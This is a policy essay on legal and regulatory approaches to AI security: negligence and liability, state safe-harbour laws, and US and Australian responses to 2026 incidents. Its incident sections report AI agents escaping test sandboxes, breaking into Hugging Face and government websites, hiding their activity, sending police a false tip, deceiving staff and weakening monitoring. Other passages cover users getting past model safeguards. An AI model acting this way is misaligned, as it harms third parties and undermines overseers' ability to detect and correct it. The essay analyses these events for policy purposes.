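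In March 1928 the tugs T.J. Hooper and Montrose were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a storm sank two of the barges. Radio forecasts had warned of the storm, and other tugs that received them had taken shelter. The two tugs had no working radio receivers, and few tug owners supplied them at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner liable, because a receiver was cheap and would have prevented the loss. He rejected the industry's custom as a defence, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new and available devices.

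A voluntary AI framework can similarly be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Suppose an attacker plants an instruction in an email that makes a hospital's chatbot open a patient's records, and the patient sues. The patient's lawyer could show the jury the NCSC guidelines or the ETSI standard as evidence that the hospital could have known about the danger and that limiting the chatbot's access was a recognised precaution. If the hospital had followed those documents, it could cite them in its defence. They would help show whether the hospital took reasonable care, but they wouldn't decide the case by themselves.

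Specific documents are more useful for this purpose than general ones. NIST's AI framework sets no minimum level of security, so it would be hard to prove that a company had fallen below it. A jury can check whether a company followed a list of specific measures, such as multi-factor login or limits on what a chatbot can open. Hand's reasoning also depends on the precaution being available. It could support a claim against a developer without multi-factor login, but would be unlikely to support one against a developer that had not reached RAND's SL5, which RAND called impossible in 2024.

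No American court appears to have decided what reasonable care requires in protecting an AI system from attack. The closest cases concern what chatbots told people. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 812 Canadian dollars because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed negligence and product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no ruling on what care the company should have taken.

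### State laws that reward a framework

Some US states have given companies a legal incentive to follow a security framework. An Ohio law in force since November 2018 gives a company sued over a data breach a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework or SP 800-53. Utah passed a similar law in 2021 and Iowa in 2023. Connecticut protects such companies only from punitive damages, and Texas has done the same since September 2025 for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. All five laws appear to still be in force.

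These laws were written for personal data and would rarely help in a case about stolen model weights. They also don't list NIST's AI framework. But NIST's planned AI overlays draw on SP 800-53, which Ohio's law lists, so a company that used the overlays would probably strengthen its defence in Ohio.

Texas also has a law on AI itself, in force since 1 January 2026. A company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or a comparable framework. The law mostly prohibits harmful uses of AI, such as encouraging self-harm, and doesn't require companies to secure their models. Colorado's 2024 AI Act offered a similar defence to companies that follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001, but legislators postponed the act before it took effect.

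### A protection that nobody buys

These pressures can still leave model weights underprotected, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer is considering a control that costs $50 million and lowers the chance of weight theft by 10 percentage points. A theft would cost the developer $200 million in lost sales and everyone else $2 billion, for example through fraud and cyberattacks by criminals using the stolen model.

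| | Loss from a theft | Value of the control (10% of the loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | $200 million | $20 million |
| Everyone else | $2 billion | $200 million |

The developer would spend $50 million to gain $20 million, so it declines the control, and society goes without $200 million of protection. Economists call the $2 billion an external cost because it falls on people who have no part in the decision. If the developer's own loss were above $500 million, as it may well be for the most valuable models, it would buy the control without outside pressure. It would still decline some more expensive control, because its own gain would be less than the price.

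Liability could correct this. The developer would break even if it expected to pay $300 million of the outside losses, or 15 per cent, because avoiding a 10 per cent chance of that bill is worth another $30 million. An insurer that covered the $300 million could have the same effect by taking $30 million off the premium, but it would have to check that the control worked. OpenAI reportedly has $300 million of cover. With a $50 million policy, the largest in the table of new AI products, the discount could be at most $5 million.

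In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Here the precaution would cost $50 million and prevent an expected $200 million in harm, so a court that made this comparison would probably find the developer careless. But a fraud victim may never learn that the criminal used a stolen model, and one who sued would have to prove that the theft made a difference. American courts also often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses.

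Even a victim that knows exactly what happened can have little leverage. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies had no contract. Hugging Face asked for a complete log of the agents' actions and $100 million of computing power for community defences. OpenAI had not agreed to either request by the time CSIS published its paper in September.

Market pressure is therefore most likely to produce protections that paying customers can check and whose failure would affect them. These include multi-factor login, separate storage for each customer's data, limits on what a chatbot can open, and tests of its accuracy. Market pressure is much less likely to produce defences against foreign intelligence services or containment for models still in testing, because most of the people those measures protect have no contract with the developer.

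## Security incidents and government responses, June to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclosed that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had entered or probed other organisations' systems. These were mostly failures to contain the agents, and customers and insurers had done little to encourage containment. In June, US federal policy on frontier models relied on voluntary cooperation. By early December the White House still preferred that approach, but Australia had announced binding rules and members of Congress had drafted several strict bills.

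### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, before the public knew about the break-ins. He had planned to sign an earlier version in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several prominent technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). The main change cut the time the government would have to examine a new model from 90 days to 30. Otherwise the order was much like the earlier drafts, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

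The executive order told agencies to protect federal computers against attacks that use AI and to work with companies on AI security, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. It also gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the agencies had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model" and design a voluntary framework for the developers of such models. Because the test concerns the damage a model could do to others, a developer could cooperate fully and still keep the model's weights on a badly protected server.

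The administration had reportedly finished the framework by 3 August, two days after the 60-day deadline, but did not publish it. According to press reports described in *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the framework asks developers of covered models to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. It exempts models whose weights anyone can download, however capable they are, including those from Chinese developers.

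The exemption is hard to justify on security grounds. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public, so an early look would be more useful for an open model than for a closed one. In theory a developer could also avoid the review by publishing its weights, though few would give away their most valuable product to save 30 days.

By its terms, the order creates no requirement to get a licence or any other approval before release. BGR reported that the industry still feared the voluntary system would become mandatory. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Anthropic found that it needed a different kind of licence.

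### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which the department can use to require a single company to get a licence to export a particular product, without writing a general rule. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and that the department sent it after researchers found ways around their safeguards.

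Anthropic took its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for less than three weeks, until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

Mills calls this the first time the United States applied export controls directly to model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, also covered weights, but the Commerce Department dropped it before enforcing it. The problem in the Anthropic case was that users could get past the safeguards, and nobody had reported a theft of weights. That is closer to misuse than to a failure of AI security.

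The government penalized Anthropic although no published standard specified how well its safeguards had to resist tampering, so the company could not have known in advance whether it complied. Other developers could learn little from the case except that the government could take a leading model off the market at short notice. In August five Democratic senators, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wrote that recent actions including this one had "raised serious concerns about process, transparency, and strategic effect".

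A government can also single out a company more easily with a letter than with a rule that covers every company. Anthropic had reason to worry about this. It was in court challenging the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk, and its October share filing warned that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny. The June letter may still have been fair, since the safeguards may well have been weak, but a published test would have made the decision easier to check.

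### What the agents reached

The debate changed in July, when OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol escaped the sandbox in which the company was testing it and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (the policy newsletter The Framework, 2026). Reuters later reported that about 700 agents had taken part and tried to hide their activity. More than 50 public interest organisations asked Congress to investigate.

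Other disclosures followed. The table draws on the August roundup and on Lau, Frame and colleagues' *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) and *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

| Made public | Developer | What its agents reached or did |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Compromised systems at Hugging Face |
| Early September | Anthropic | Reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test, the fourth such incident the company had disclosed |
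| September | OpenAI | Broke into or probed US and Australian government websites |
| September | Google | Broke into or probed outside systems |
| 2 October | OpenAI | Hacked another Australian government website |
| 9 October | Anthropic | Tried to apply for visas on a State Department website, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and avoided a fee for public data on a state website |
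| 20 October | OpenAI | Tried to deceive staff and weakened the company's monitoring during internal coding work |

In June, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, but the incident became public only in September. A rule requiring quick reports could have shortened that delay if its definition of an incident covered break-ins without deaths or huge losses, which California's definition normally doesn't.

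The direct damage from several of these incidents seems modest. The state website in Anthropic's October disclosure, for example, held voter data that Georgia makes available to the public. But the agents did things that would get a human employee into serious trouble, and the organisations affected had never agreed to take part in a test.

Counting incidents is a poor way to compare developers. Nearly everything the public knows comes from the companies' own disclosures, so a company that searches its logs carefully will look worse than one that doesn't. Anthropic's four disclosures by early September may reflect weaker containment, better detection or greater openness. Independent evaluators with access to the logs could help distinguish between these explanations, which is one reason nearly every later proposal includes such evaluators.

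### The first bills in Congress

Congress was already working on frontier AI when the Hugging Face break-in happened. On 21 July, Senator Mark Warner presented a package of bills that included safety tests before release. Two days later, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The Framework notes that they introduced it only days after the break-in.

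The FRONTIER Act also went to committee on 23 July, with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)). They had probably drafted most of it before they knew about the Hugging Face incident. A date stamp on the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the text was ready on 22 July, and Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that in August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was still trying to add a section on containment because of the incident. The incident therefore seems to have changed what some legislators wanted in a bill they had started for other reasons.

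The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require frontier developers to publish a report on each new or substantially modified model and to tell the government about critical safety incidents. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models used only by their own staff. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. The maximum under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost a company up to $30 million under the federal bill and up to $1 million under the state law.

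The July bill left most of the detail to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, license private verification organisations and decide what their assessments must cover. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line in the definitions creates the post. An official's rules are easier to update than a statute, but nobody could tell from the bill how strict they would be.

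In September, Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government stop the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Two days after that report, a coalition of campaign groups, ranging from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI (2026)). The groups cited the summer's incidents and whistleblower accounts, and asked for binding standards written by the government, compulsory independent audits, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Government-written standards would go beyond laws like SB 53, under which each company writes its own framework.

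Neither the draft nor the letter led to a law that month. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Senators usually try to fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, so a failed attempt is weak evidence of how a full vote would go.

### OpenAI's pause and its new containment rules

Some developers started to restrain themselves before any law required it. In early September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused it and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He also promised to give outside evaluators access inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would match the commitment. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay but announced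 no similar commitments.

A voluntary agreement among AI companies to slow down has a legal problem that a government rule would largely avoid. Four paying customers of the companies' chatbots filed a proposed class action alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by slowing down together. The case may fail, but it gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against voluntary coordination.

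OpenAI went further than the pledge and stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. According to its account, *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and was prompted by a research model that had gained limited internet access. Lau and colleagues date the pause to 25 September, probably because the news came out that day. On 28 September the company also said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns.

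The pause ended with new containment rules. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a written safety case (an evidence-based argument that a model is safe enough) and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release.

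The ban on live internet access is probably the most useful of these rules for a future regulator, because it is prescriptive and an inspector could check it by examining the network. The 35-second limit is a weaker safeguard because it counts only from the order to stop. In June an agent reached the Medicare portal and there was no public alarm for months, so detecting a problem may take longer than stopping the agent. The agents in OpenAI's disclosure of 20 October had weakened the monitoring that staff would rely on to detect a problem.

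OpenAI can drop these rules whenever it wants. On 29 September the New York Times reported that executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If the report is accurate, the company already had people who understood the risk and lacked only a reason to listen to them, which an outside penalty would have provided.

### The September accord and the auditor deadline

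In September, President Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" and then, on the 19th, promised that his administration would not hinder the industry. On September 29, he signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The companies agreed to set up internal controls and dedicated oversight teams, hire independent auditors, and have an independent committee review the auditors' findings.

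The accord's promise of outside auditors addresses the greatest weakness of the 2023 White House commitments, which was that nobody outside the companies could verify them. But the accord is still voluntary, so a company that broke it would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the White House.

Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to run federal policy on advanced AI, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Clayton promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the end of January 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

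The 31 December deadline makes the accord's vaguest promise easy to check, since a company will either have an auditor by then or not. The deadline falls a year before Illinois requires its first audits. The force has no obvious legal power to fine a company that misses it. Its influence depends on other actions the government can take, and after Anthropic's experience in June, few developers would assume those actions are harmless.

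Hiring an auditor does little to establish whether an AI developer's systems are secure. Without an agreed standard, the auditor and developer decide in their contract what the audit covers. The auditor might test whether an agent can leave its sandbox, or might only read the developer's policies to confirm that they exist.

Federal agencies have started on such a standard for containment. On 16 October, NIST's AI centre, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while developers train or test advanced agents. They include limiting the tools and networks an agent can use and keeping monitoring systems out of its reach. Both are specific enough for an auditor to check. Protecting the monitoring systems is also relevant to the tampering that OpenAI disclosed four days later.

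The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating whether OpenAI and Anthropic violated existing consumer protection law. In October it subpoenaed both companies for documents about the recent incidents and their safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It later demanded that Anthropic executives testify. Because the investigation concerns consumer protection, it probably depends partly on what the companies told customers about safety. If so, a company would face more legal risk for making a false safety promise than for having a poor sandbox it had never described. In a separate case, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

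### Australia's plan

On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that Australia would create a regulator to enforce binding standards on frontier AI companies. He said the standards would require companies to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. Companies that failed to comply would face significant penalties (Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026)).

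Australia plans to impose six duties on frontier AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). They include risk assessments and continuing disclosure of a company's safety and security framework (White, *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*). The rules would cover every frontier company that wants to operate in Australia (Deccan Chronicle, *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal*, 2026). The government describes these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. Legislators would have to turn that description into a threshold like those in the American state laws, or companies could dispute whether it applies to them.

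The duty to maintain security controls during development is the most important part of the plan for containment. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face escaped from a test, and European lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models during testing. The Australian duty would clearly cover them if the final text follows the announcement. Enforcing it would be harder, because most testing happens in other countries and an Australian inspector could not simply enter a data centre in California.

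The plan is not law, although some reports have described it as if it were. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, used the headline "Australia Legislates Six AI Safety Obligations" but expects legislation in early 2027. EconoTimes reported on the day of the announcement that the government had set no date for introducing the bill. The size of the penalties is also undecided. Separate privacy rules from a 2024 act take effect on 10 December 2026, which may have added to the confusion.

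Albanese promised national AI standards in July, before the government knew of the Medicare break-in. A new Office of AI in his department would draft them, with legislation expected in early 2027. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* describes that plan as covering energy use by data centres and payment for Australian creative workers. The security duties came after September, when the government learned of the break-in and commissioned a rapid review. It could add them to a legislative programme already under way, which helps explain why the announcement came within about two months.

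The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider making AI companies report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, meaning cases where a model acts against its developer's intentions. The review also raised criminal penalties for the worst failures to comply. Accepting a recommendation to consider a measure doesn't guarantee that the bill will include it, though Albanese has since promised compulsory incident reports.

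### Four proposals in Congress

In the newsletter Transformer, Hashim and colleagues judged that Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI by early December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and later a discussion draft. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December (Targeted News Service). Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act without the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with her.

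All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ in how much they require before that point.

| | SAFE AI draft | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Government-set safety standards and a release test | A release test, through a licence | Evaluations; no binding federal safety standards |
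| Who writes the rules | Commerce Department, including its AI centre CAISI | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Who checks | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| When a model needs testing or approval | Before staff use it and before release | Before release | Set by the regulator's evaluation system |
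| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these three is mainly an AI security standard, and Hashim and colleagues mention no rule on securing model weights in any of them. The SAFE draft comes closest, because officials could write security measures into its standards. The MONITOR Act's effect on security would depend largely on whether the regulator considered a developer's own security when deciding on a licence.

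The timing of a release test also matters for containment. Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March, tests its hacking skills in April, lets staff use it from May and plans to sell it in July. If the model escapes during the April test, a licence required by July comes too late. The SAFE draft's check before internal use would happen by May, which is earlier but still after the escape. Only a rule on testing conditions would apply in April. The SAFE standards could include one, and so could a version of the FRONTIER Act with the containment language that Subramanyam wanted.

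The SAFE draft would also address escapes by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would help victims such as Hugging Face and give developers a financial reason to improve containment before they first test a model.

SAFE goes beyond security in that CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified amount of meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

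The sponsors present the proposal as a direct response to the year's events. Jacobs complained that AI developers regulate themselves "while their own models break out of test environments", and Beyer cited recent incidents and expert warnings. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also lists civil penalties and mandatory incident reports. Maloy is a Republican, which makes SAFE the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.

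The American AI Security Act reached Congress on 18 September and would impose mandatory requirements, according to Mills, whereas the June executive order relies on cooperation. Hashim and colleagues leave the act out of their comparison, but it shows that some legislators wanted binding federal rules before the September accord and well before the December bills.

Anthropic circulated a milder draft in October. Under it, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess frontier models and have 72 hours to report any imminent risk. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model created a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. SB 53 uses nearly the same numbers to define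 a catastrophic risk, and the Hugging Face break-in fell outside that law. After safety advocates criticized the draft, Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

Anthropic's draft and the September Senate draft would both have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. None of the three December proposals overrides stronger state laws. The campaign groups had asked for this in their letter, though the incidents and the change in public opinion probably had more effect.

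Most of the SAFE draft would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it quickly, on 1 March 2027, most provisions would not start until 1 September 2028, eight months after the first audits in Illinois. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders to halt a dangerous model would begin almost immediately, well before most of the standards meant to prevent such dangers applied.

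## Arguments for and against early requirements

Congress, the Australian government and the European standards bodies are deciding which security measures to make compulsory while attacks on AI systems and the defences against them are still changing. This is early codification, or writing security requirements into binding rules before practice and measurement have settled. The main dispute is over which measures a government can sensibly make mandatory now.

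### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described why such rules are hard to time. While a technology is new, a government can change it cheaply, but nobody knows yet what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, companies have built factories and signed contracts around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Thicker walls and separate networks are easy to add to an AI data centre while it is still being designed, but at that stage the owner can only guess whether foreign spies will target it. After a theft, the owner knows the threat is real but has to add these protections by rebuilding around running machines.

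Like technologies, rules are hard to change once they are established, because auditors, consultants and certificates depend on them. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which is a useful test for security requirements.

### Who bears the harm

The economic case for early rules is that outsiders bear much of the harm from weak security, as in the earlier example of a control that no developer would buy. The policy institute IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, makes this argument about AI data centres in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*. Mitch and colleagues found the same reasoning behind the former US security rules for chemical plants. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such a site, and its owner would bear only part of the harm from an attack.

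Opponents of new rules can reply that courts already make careless companies pay damages. An essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, points out that developers owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably endanger. The duty covers how they store a model and doesn't depend on a contract, so a stranger who suffers physical harm or property damage could sue.

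The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, answers that victims can't prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence. It has published a model bill for strict liability, which would remove the need to prove negligence. Strict liability would help a company like Hugging Face, which knows whose agents broke in, far more than a fraud victim who can't trace the crime to a stolen model. Liability is therefore a poor substitute for rules on protecting weights, though a better one for rules on containment.

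### Protection that takes years to build

Requirements that wait for proof of a serious theft may come too late, because some protections take years to build. Thiergart and colleagues want a developer to be able to reach SL5, the highest security level on RAND's scale, within six months of deciding to, which is possible only if its secure buildings and chips are ready beforehand. Chip makers need years to develop new security features, and customers have to request them before the design is finished.

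Early requirements can be justified even if an attack isn't certain. Suppose shielding and separate networks add $100 million to the cost of a data centre during construction, or $400 million afterwards. Building them in is cheaper on average if the chance of needing them is above 25 per cent (100 ÷ 400). An even smaller chance would justify the early spending if thieves might also strike before the owner finishes the later work.

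But the case for investing early does not always justify legislating early. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against the most capable states. If lawmakers had copied the March 2026 draft into a statute, they might have required companies to carry data between sites on physical drives for years before learning that a good encrypted link was enough. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which looks for gaps in data centre security, was still an initial public draft in July.

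Part of the work may also be quicker than experts thought. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility for running finished models and says a company could build it today with proven technology. The facility has limited connections, fixed software and strict entry rules, so RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A chatbot with millions of users would not fit these limits.

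A modest early rule would require developers to show that a new data centre could be upgraded to a higher security level later, without requiring the upgrade yet. This would let lawmakers require the higher level later, at a fairly low cost now, and they could drop the rule if it proved unnecessary.

### A common floor for competitors

Security takes money and slows researchers down. A developer that suspects its rivals of neglecting security has a reason to do the same, which Mitch and colleagues call a "race to the bottom". A binding minimum removes most of the disadvantage of being more careful than competitors. It would also let companies adopt the same precautions without the antitrust risk of agreeing on them privately. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 only if the whole field adopts it, which suggests that this competitive pressure is real.

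The main reply is that a national minimum standard does not bind foreign developers. Mitch and colleagues acknowledge that strict requirements could slow even rich American developers and help foreign competitors, such as those in China, that may not face similar rules. This objection is serious for expensive requirements but weaker for basic protection of model weights, because a foreign competitor gains far more from copying a poorly secured American model than from a few weeks' delay in American development.

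### The record of voluntary promises

A coalition of 20 organisations that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 considers the voluntary approach a failure (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They complain that companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models, and that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether developers keep their own security commitments. Some members of Congress also support mandatory requirements. Johnson (2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration in October to mandate federal standards and independent testing. They also want agencies to test more rigorously whether models can evade a sandbox.

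The summer's escapes are weaker evidence of broken promises than the coalition suggests, because the 2023 security promises concerned theft of model weights and insider threats, while the escapes were containment failures. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI, 2026) reports that Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute had also announced serious containment failures by 24 August. The British institute is a government body with no product to sell, so commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation.

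The case for a voluntary approach also has a weakness. In *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (Washington Examiner, May 2026), Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute argued that the government already had the tools it needed, including NIST's guidelines and most frontier developers' agreements to let a federal centre test their models before launch. Two months later, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, so a check before launch would have come too late. The record supports requiring developers to contain their models, which nobody was clearly obliged to do, more than it supports the claim that voluntary promises never work.

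### Immature methods

In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) makes Cato's broader case against early rules, arguing that technology moves faster than law and that a rule written for today's systems may prevent better ones. Huddleston compares predicting AI's path in 2026 to predicting the internet's in 1996, and blames Europe's data protection law for initially keeping some AI products off the European market.

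Security engineers worry more specifically that a law could require something no company can deliver. Thiergart and colleagues say that reliably detecting harmful content hidden in outside data is an unsolved research problem, and that the best available measures are insufficient against sophisticated attackers. If a law required reliable detection, companies would break it or, more likely, adopt a weaker definition of "reliable".

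This objection is strong against some requirements but weak against others. Multi-factor login, for example, is decades old and doesn't restrict what anybody may build with a model, so the comparison with the early internet hardly applies to it. Huddleston also accepts that specific concerns, including cybersecurity, may need a specific response. Cato takes a similar position in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), favoring light rules that address core concerns. Cato and the coalition disagree sharply about who should write the rules for AI in general, but both might accept a short list of long-established security measures.

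### Forced password changes

Rules can also preserve bad practice after experts have abandoned it, and passwords are one test of this argument. For years, security guides told organisations to make staff change their passwords every few months, so that a stolen one would soon stop working. Staff responded with small changes, such as replacing "Summer1" with "Summer2". In 2010, researchers at the University of North Carolina reported that an attacker who knew someone's old password could break into 17 per cent of accounts with about five guesses.

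In June 2017 NIST advised organisations to stop requiring regular password changes and to require a new password only when there was evidence that someone had stolen the old one. In 2025 it prohibited organisations that follow its guideline from requiring regular changes.

Binding rules changed more slowly. The payment card standard had required password changes every 90 days since its first version in 2004. It offered an alternative in March 2022, 57 months after NIST's advice, and companies could keep using the older version until March 2024. The new version still keeps the 90-day change as one of two options for accounts protected only by a password. The US grid standards that took effect in 2016 required a change at least every 15 months for such accounts, and NERC kept that rule after NIST changed its advice.

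So the freezing argument is right about this case, and a delay of nearly five years is long for an industry body that can revise its rules without a legislature. But the same card standard required firewalls and unique logins, which are still good practice. The requirement that became outdated was a fixed interval for password changes, which had little evidence behind it. Advice can freeze as well. NIST's guidance helped to spread forced password changes in the early 2000s, and NIST took more than a decade to reverse it. Many companies with no legal duty to force password changes did so out of habit.

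The mistake also did fairly little harm, mostly annoyance and weaker passwords. An AI rule that is hard to change could do more harm if, for example, it specified one sandbox design and attackers then learned to break it. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by putting the aim in the law and details such as the interval, product or design in a separate document that somebody has to review.

### Small firms and paperwork

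Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it burdens small firms most. A security programme that costs $5 million a year equals 1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, but 0.05 per cent for one that earns $10 billion. Mitch and colleagues found that many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, see the Pentagon's security requirements as a serious barrier, and that some have avoided or left defence work because of them.

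Legislators usually respond by setting a threshold, such as the $500 million revenue threshold in the three state laws. This protects most start-ups, but it also exempts small companies with powerful models that thieves would still want to steal. A shorter list of cheap measures, with government help to carry them out, would probably suit these companies better. The US government already offers small defence suppliers free counselling and training.

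Paperwork can displace security work in companies of any size. An expert told Mitch and colleagues that organisations under rigid rules may complete the checklist and assume they are secure. The inspectors' tools can fail too. In independent tests, some scanners used to check compliance with the payment card standard missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates.

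But the results were worse without inspection. When the US health department began auditing medical organisations that had mostly assessed themselves, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for patients' records. Pentagon auditors who checked a sample of contractors in 2019 found that some did not use multi-factor login, although they had attested to their own compliance. Inspectors could sensibly address the paperwork objection by attacking the system and reading fewer policies.

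Enforcement takes staff. The health department at one point had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations, or about one for every 16,000. A regulator of frontier developers would have a far easier task because it would have only a handful of companies to visit, but it would need staff skilled enough to test them.

### Open-weight models

A duty to keep weights secret makes no sense for a developer that publishes them. Imposing it by law would in effect ban open models and deprive defenders of a useful tool. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, points out that Hugging Face investigated its own break-in with GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, after the safeguards on Western commercial models had blocked its attempts. Even specialists treat open models separately. Lisa Thiergart, for example, limited her talk *Security* to closed weights.

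Drafters can avoid most of this conflict with one clause that exempts published weights. The European Commission's code ends the duty to guard a model when its developer publishes the weights, and the American state laws cover only unreleased weights. A developer who plans to publish should still protect the weights until then, because tampering before release would reach every user. Release rules, rather than security standards, should address whether some models are too dangerous to publish.

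### Existing law and known good practice

At a House hearing on 2 December, Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, noted that fraud, theft and unauthorised access to computers are already illegal, and asked where those laws fall short. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, called for the agency to keep using its existing power to investigate developers' data security. White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents* also reports that Chilson allowed that a clearly defined duty to reduce grave risks could follow if current law gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harm.

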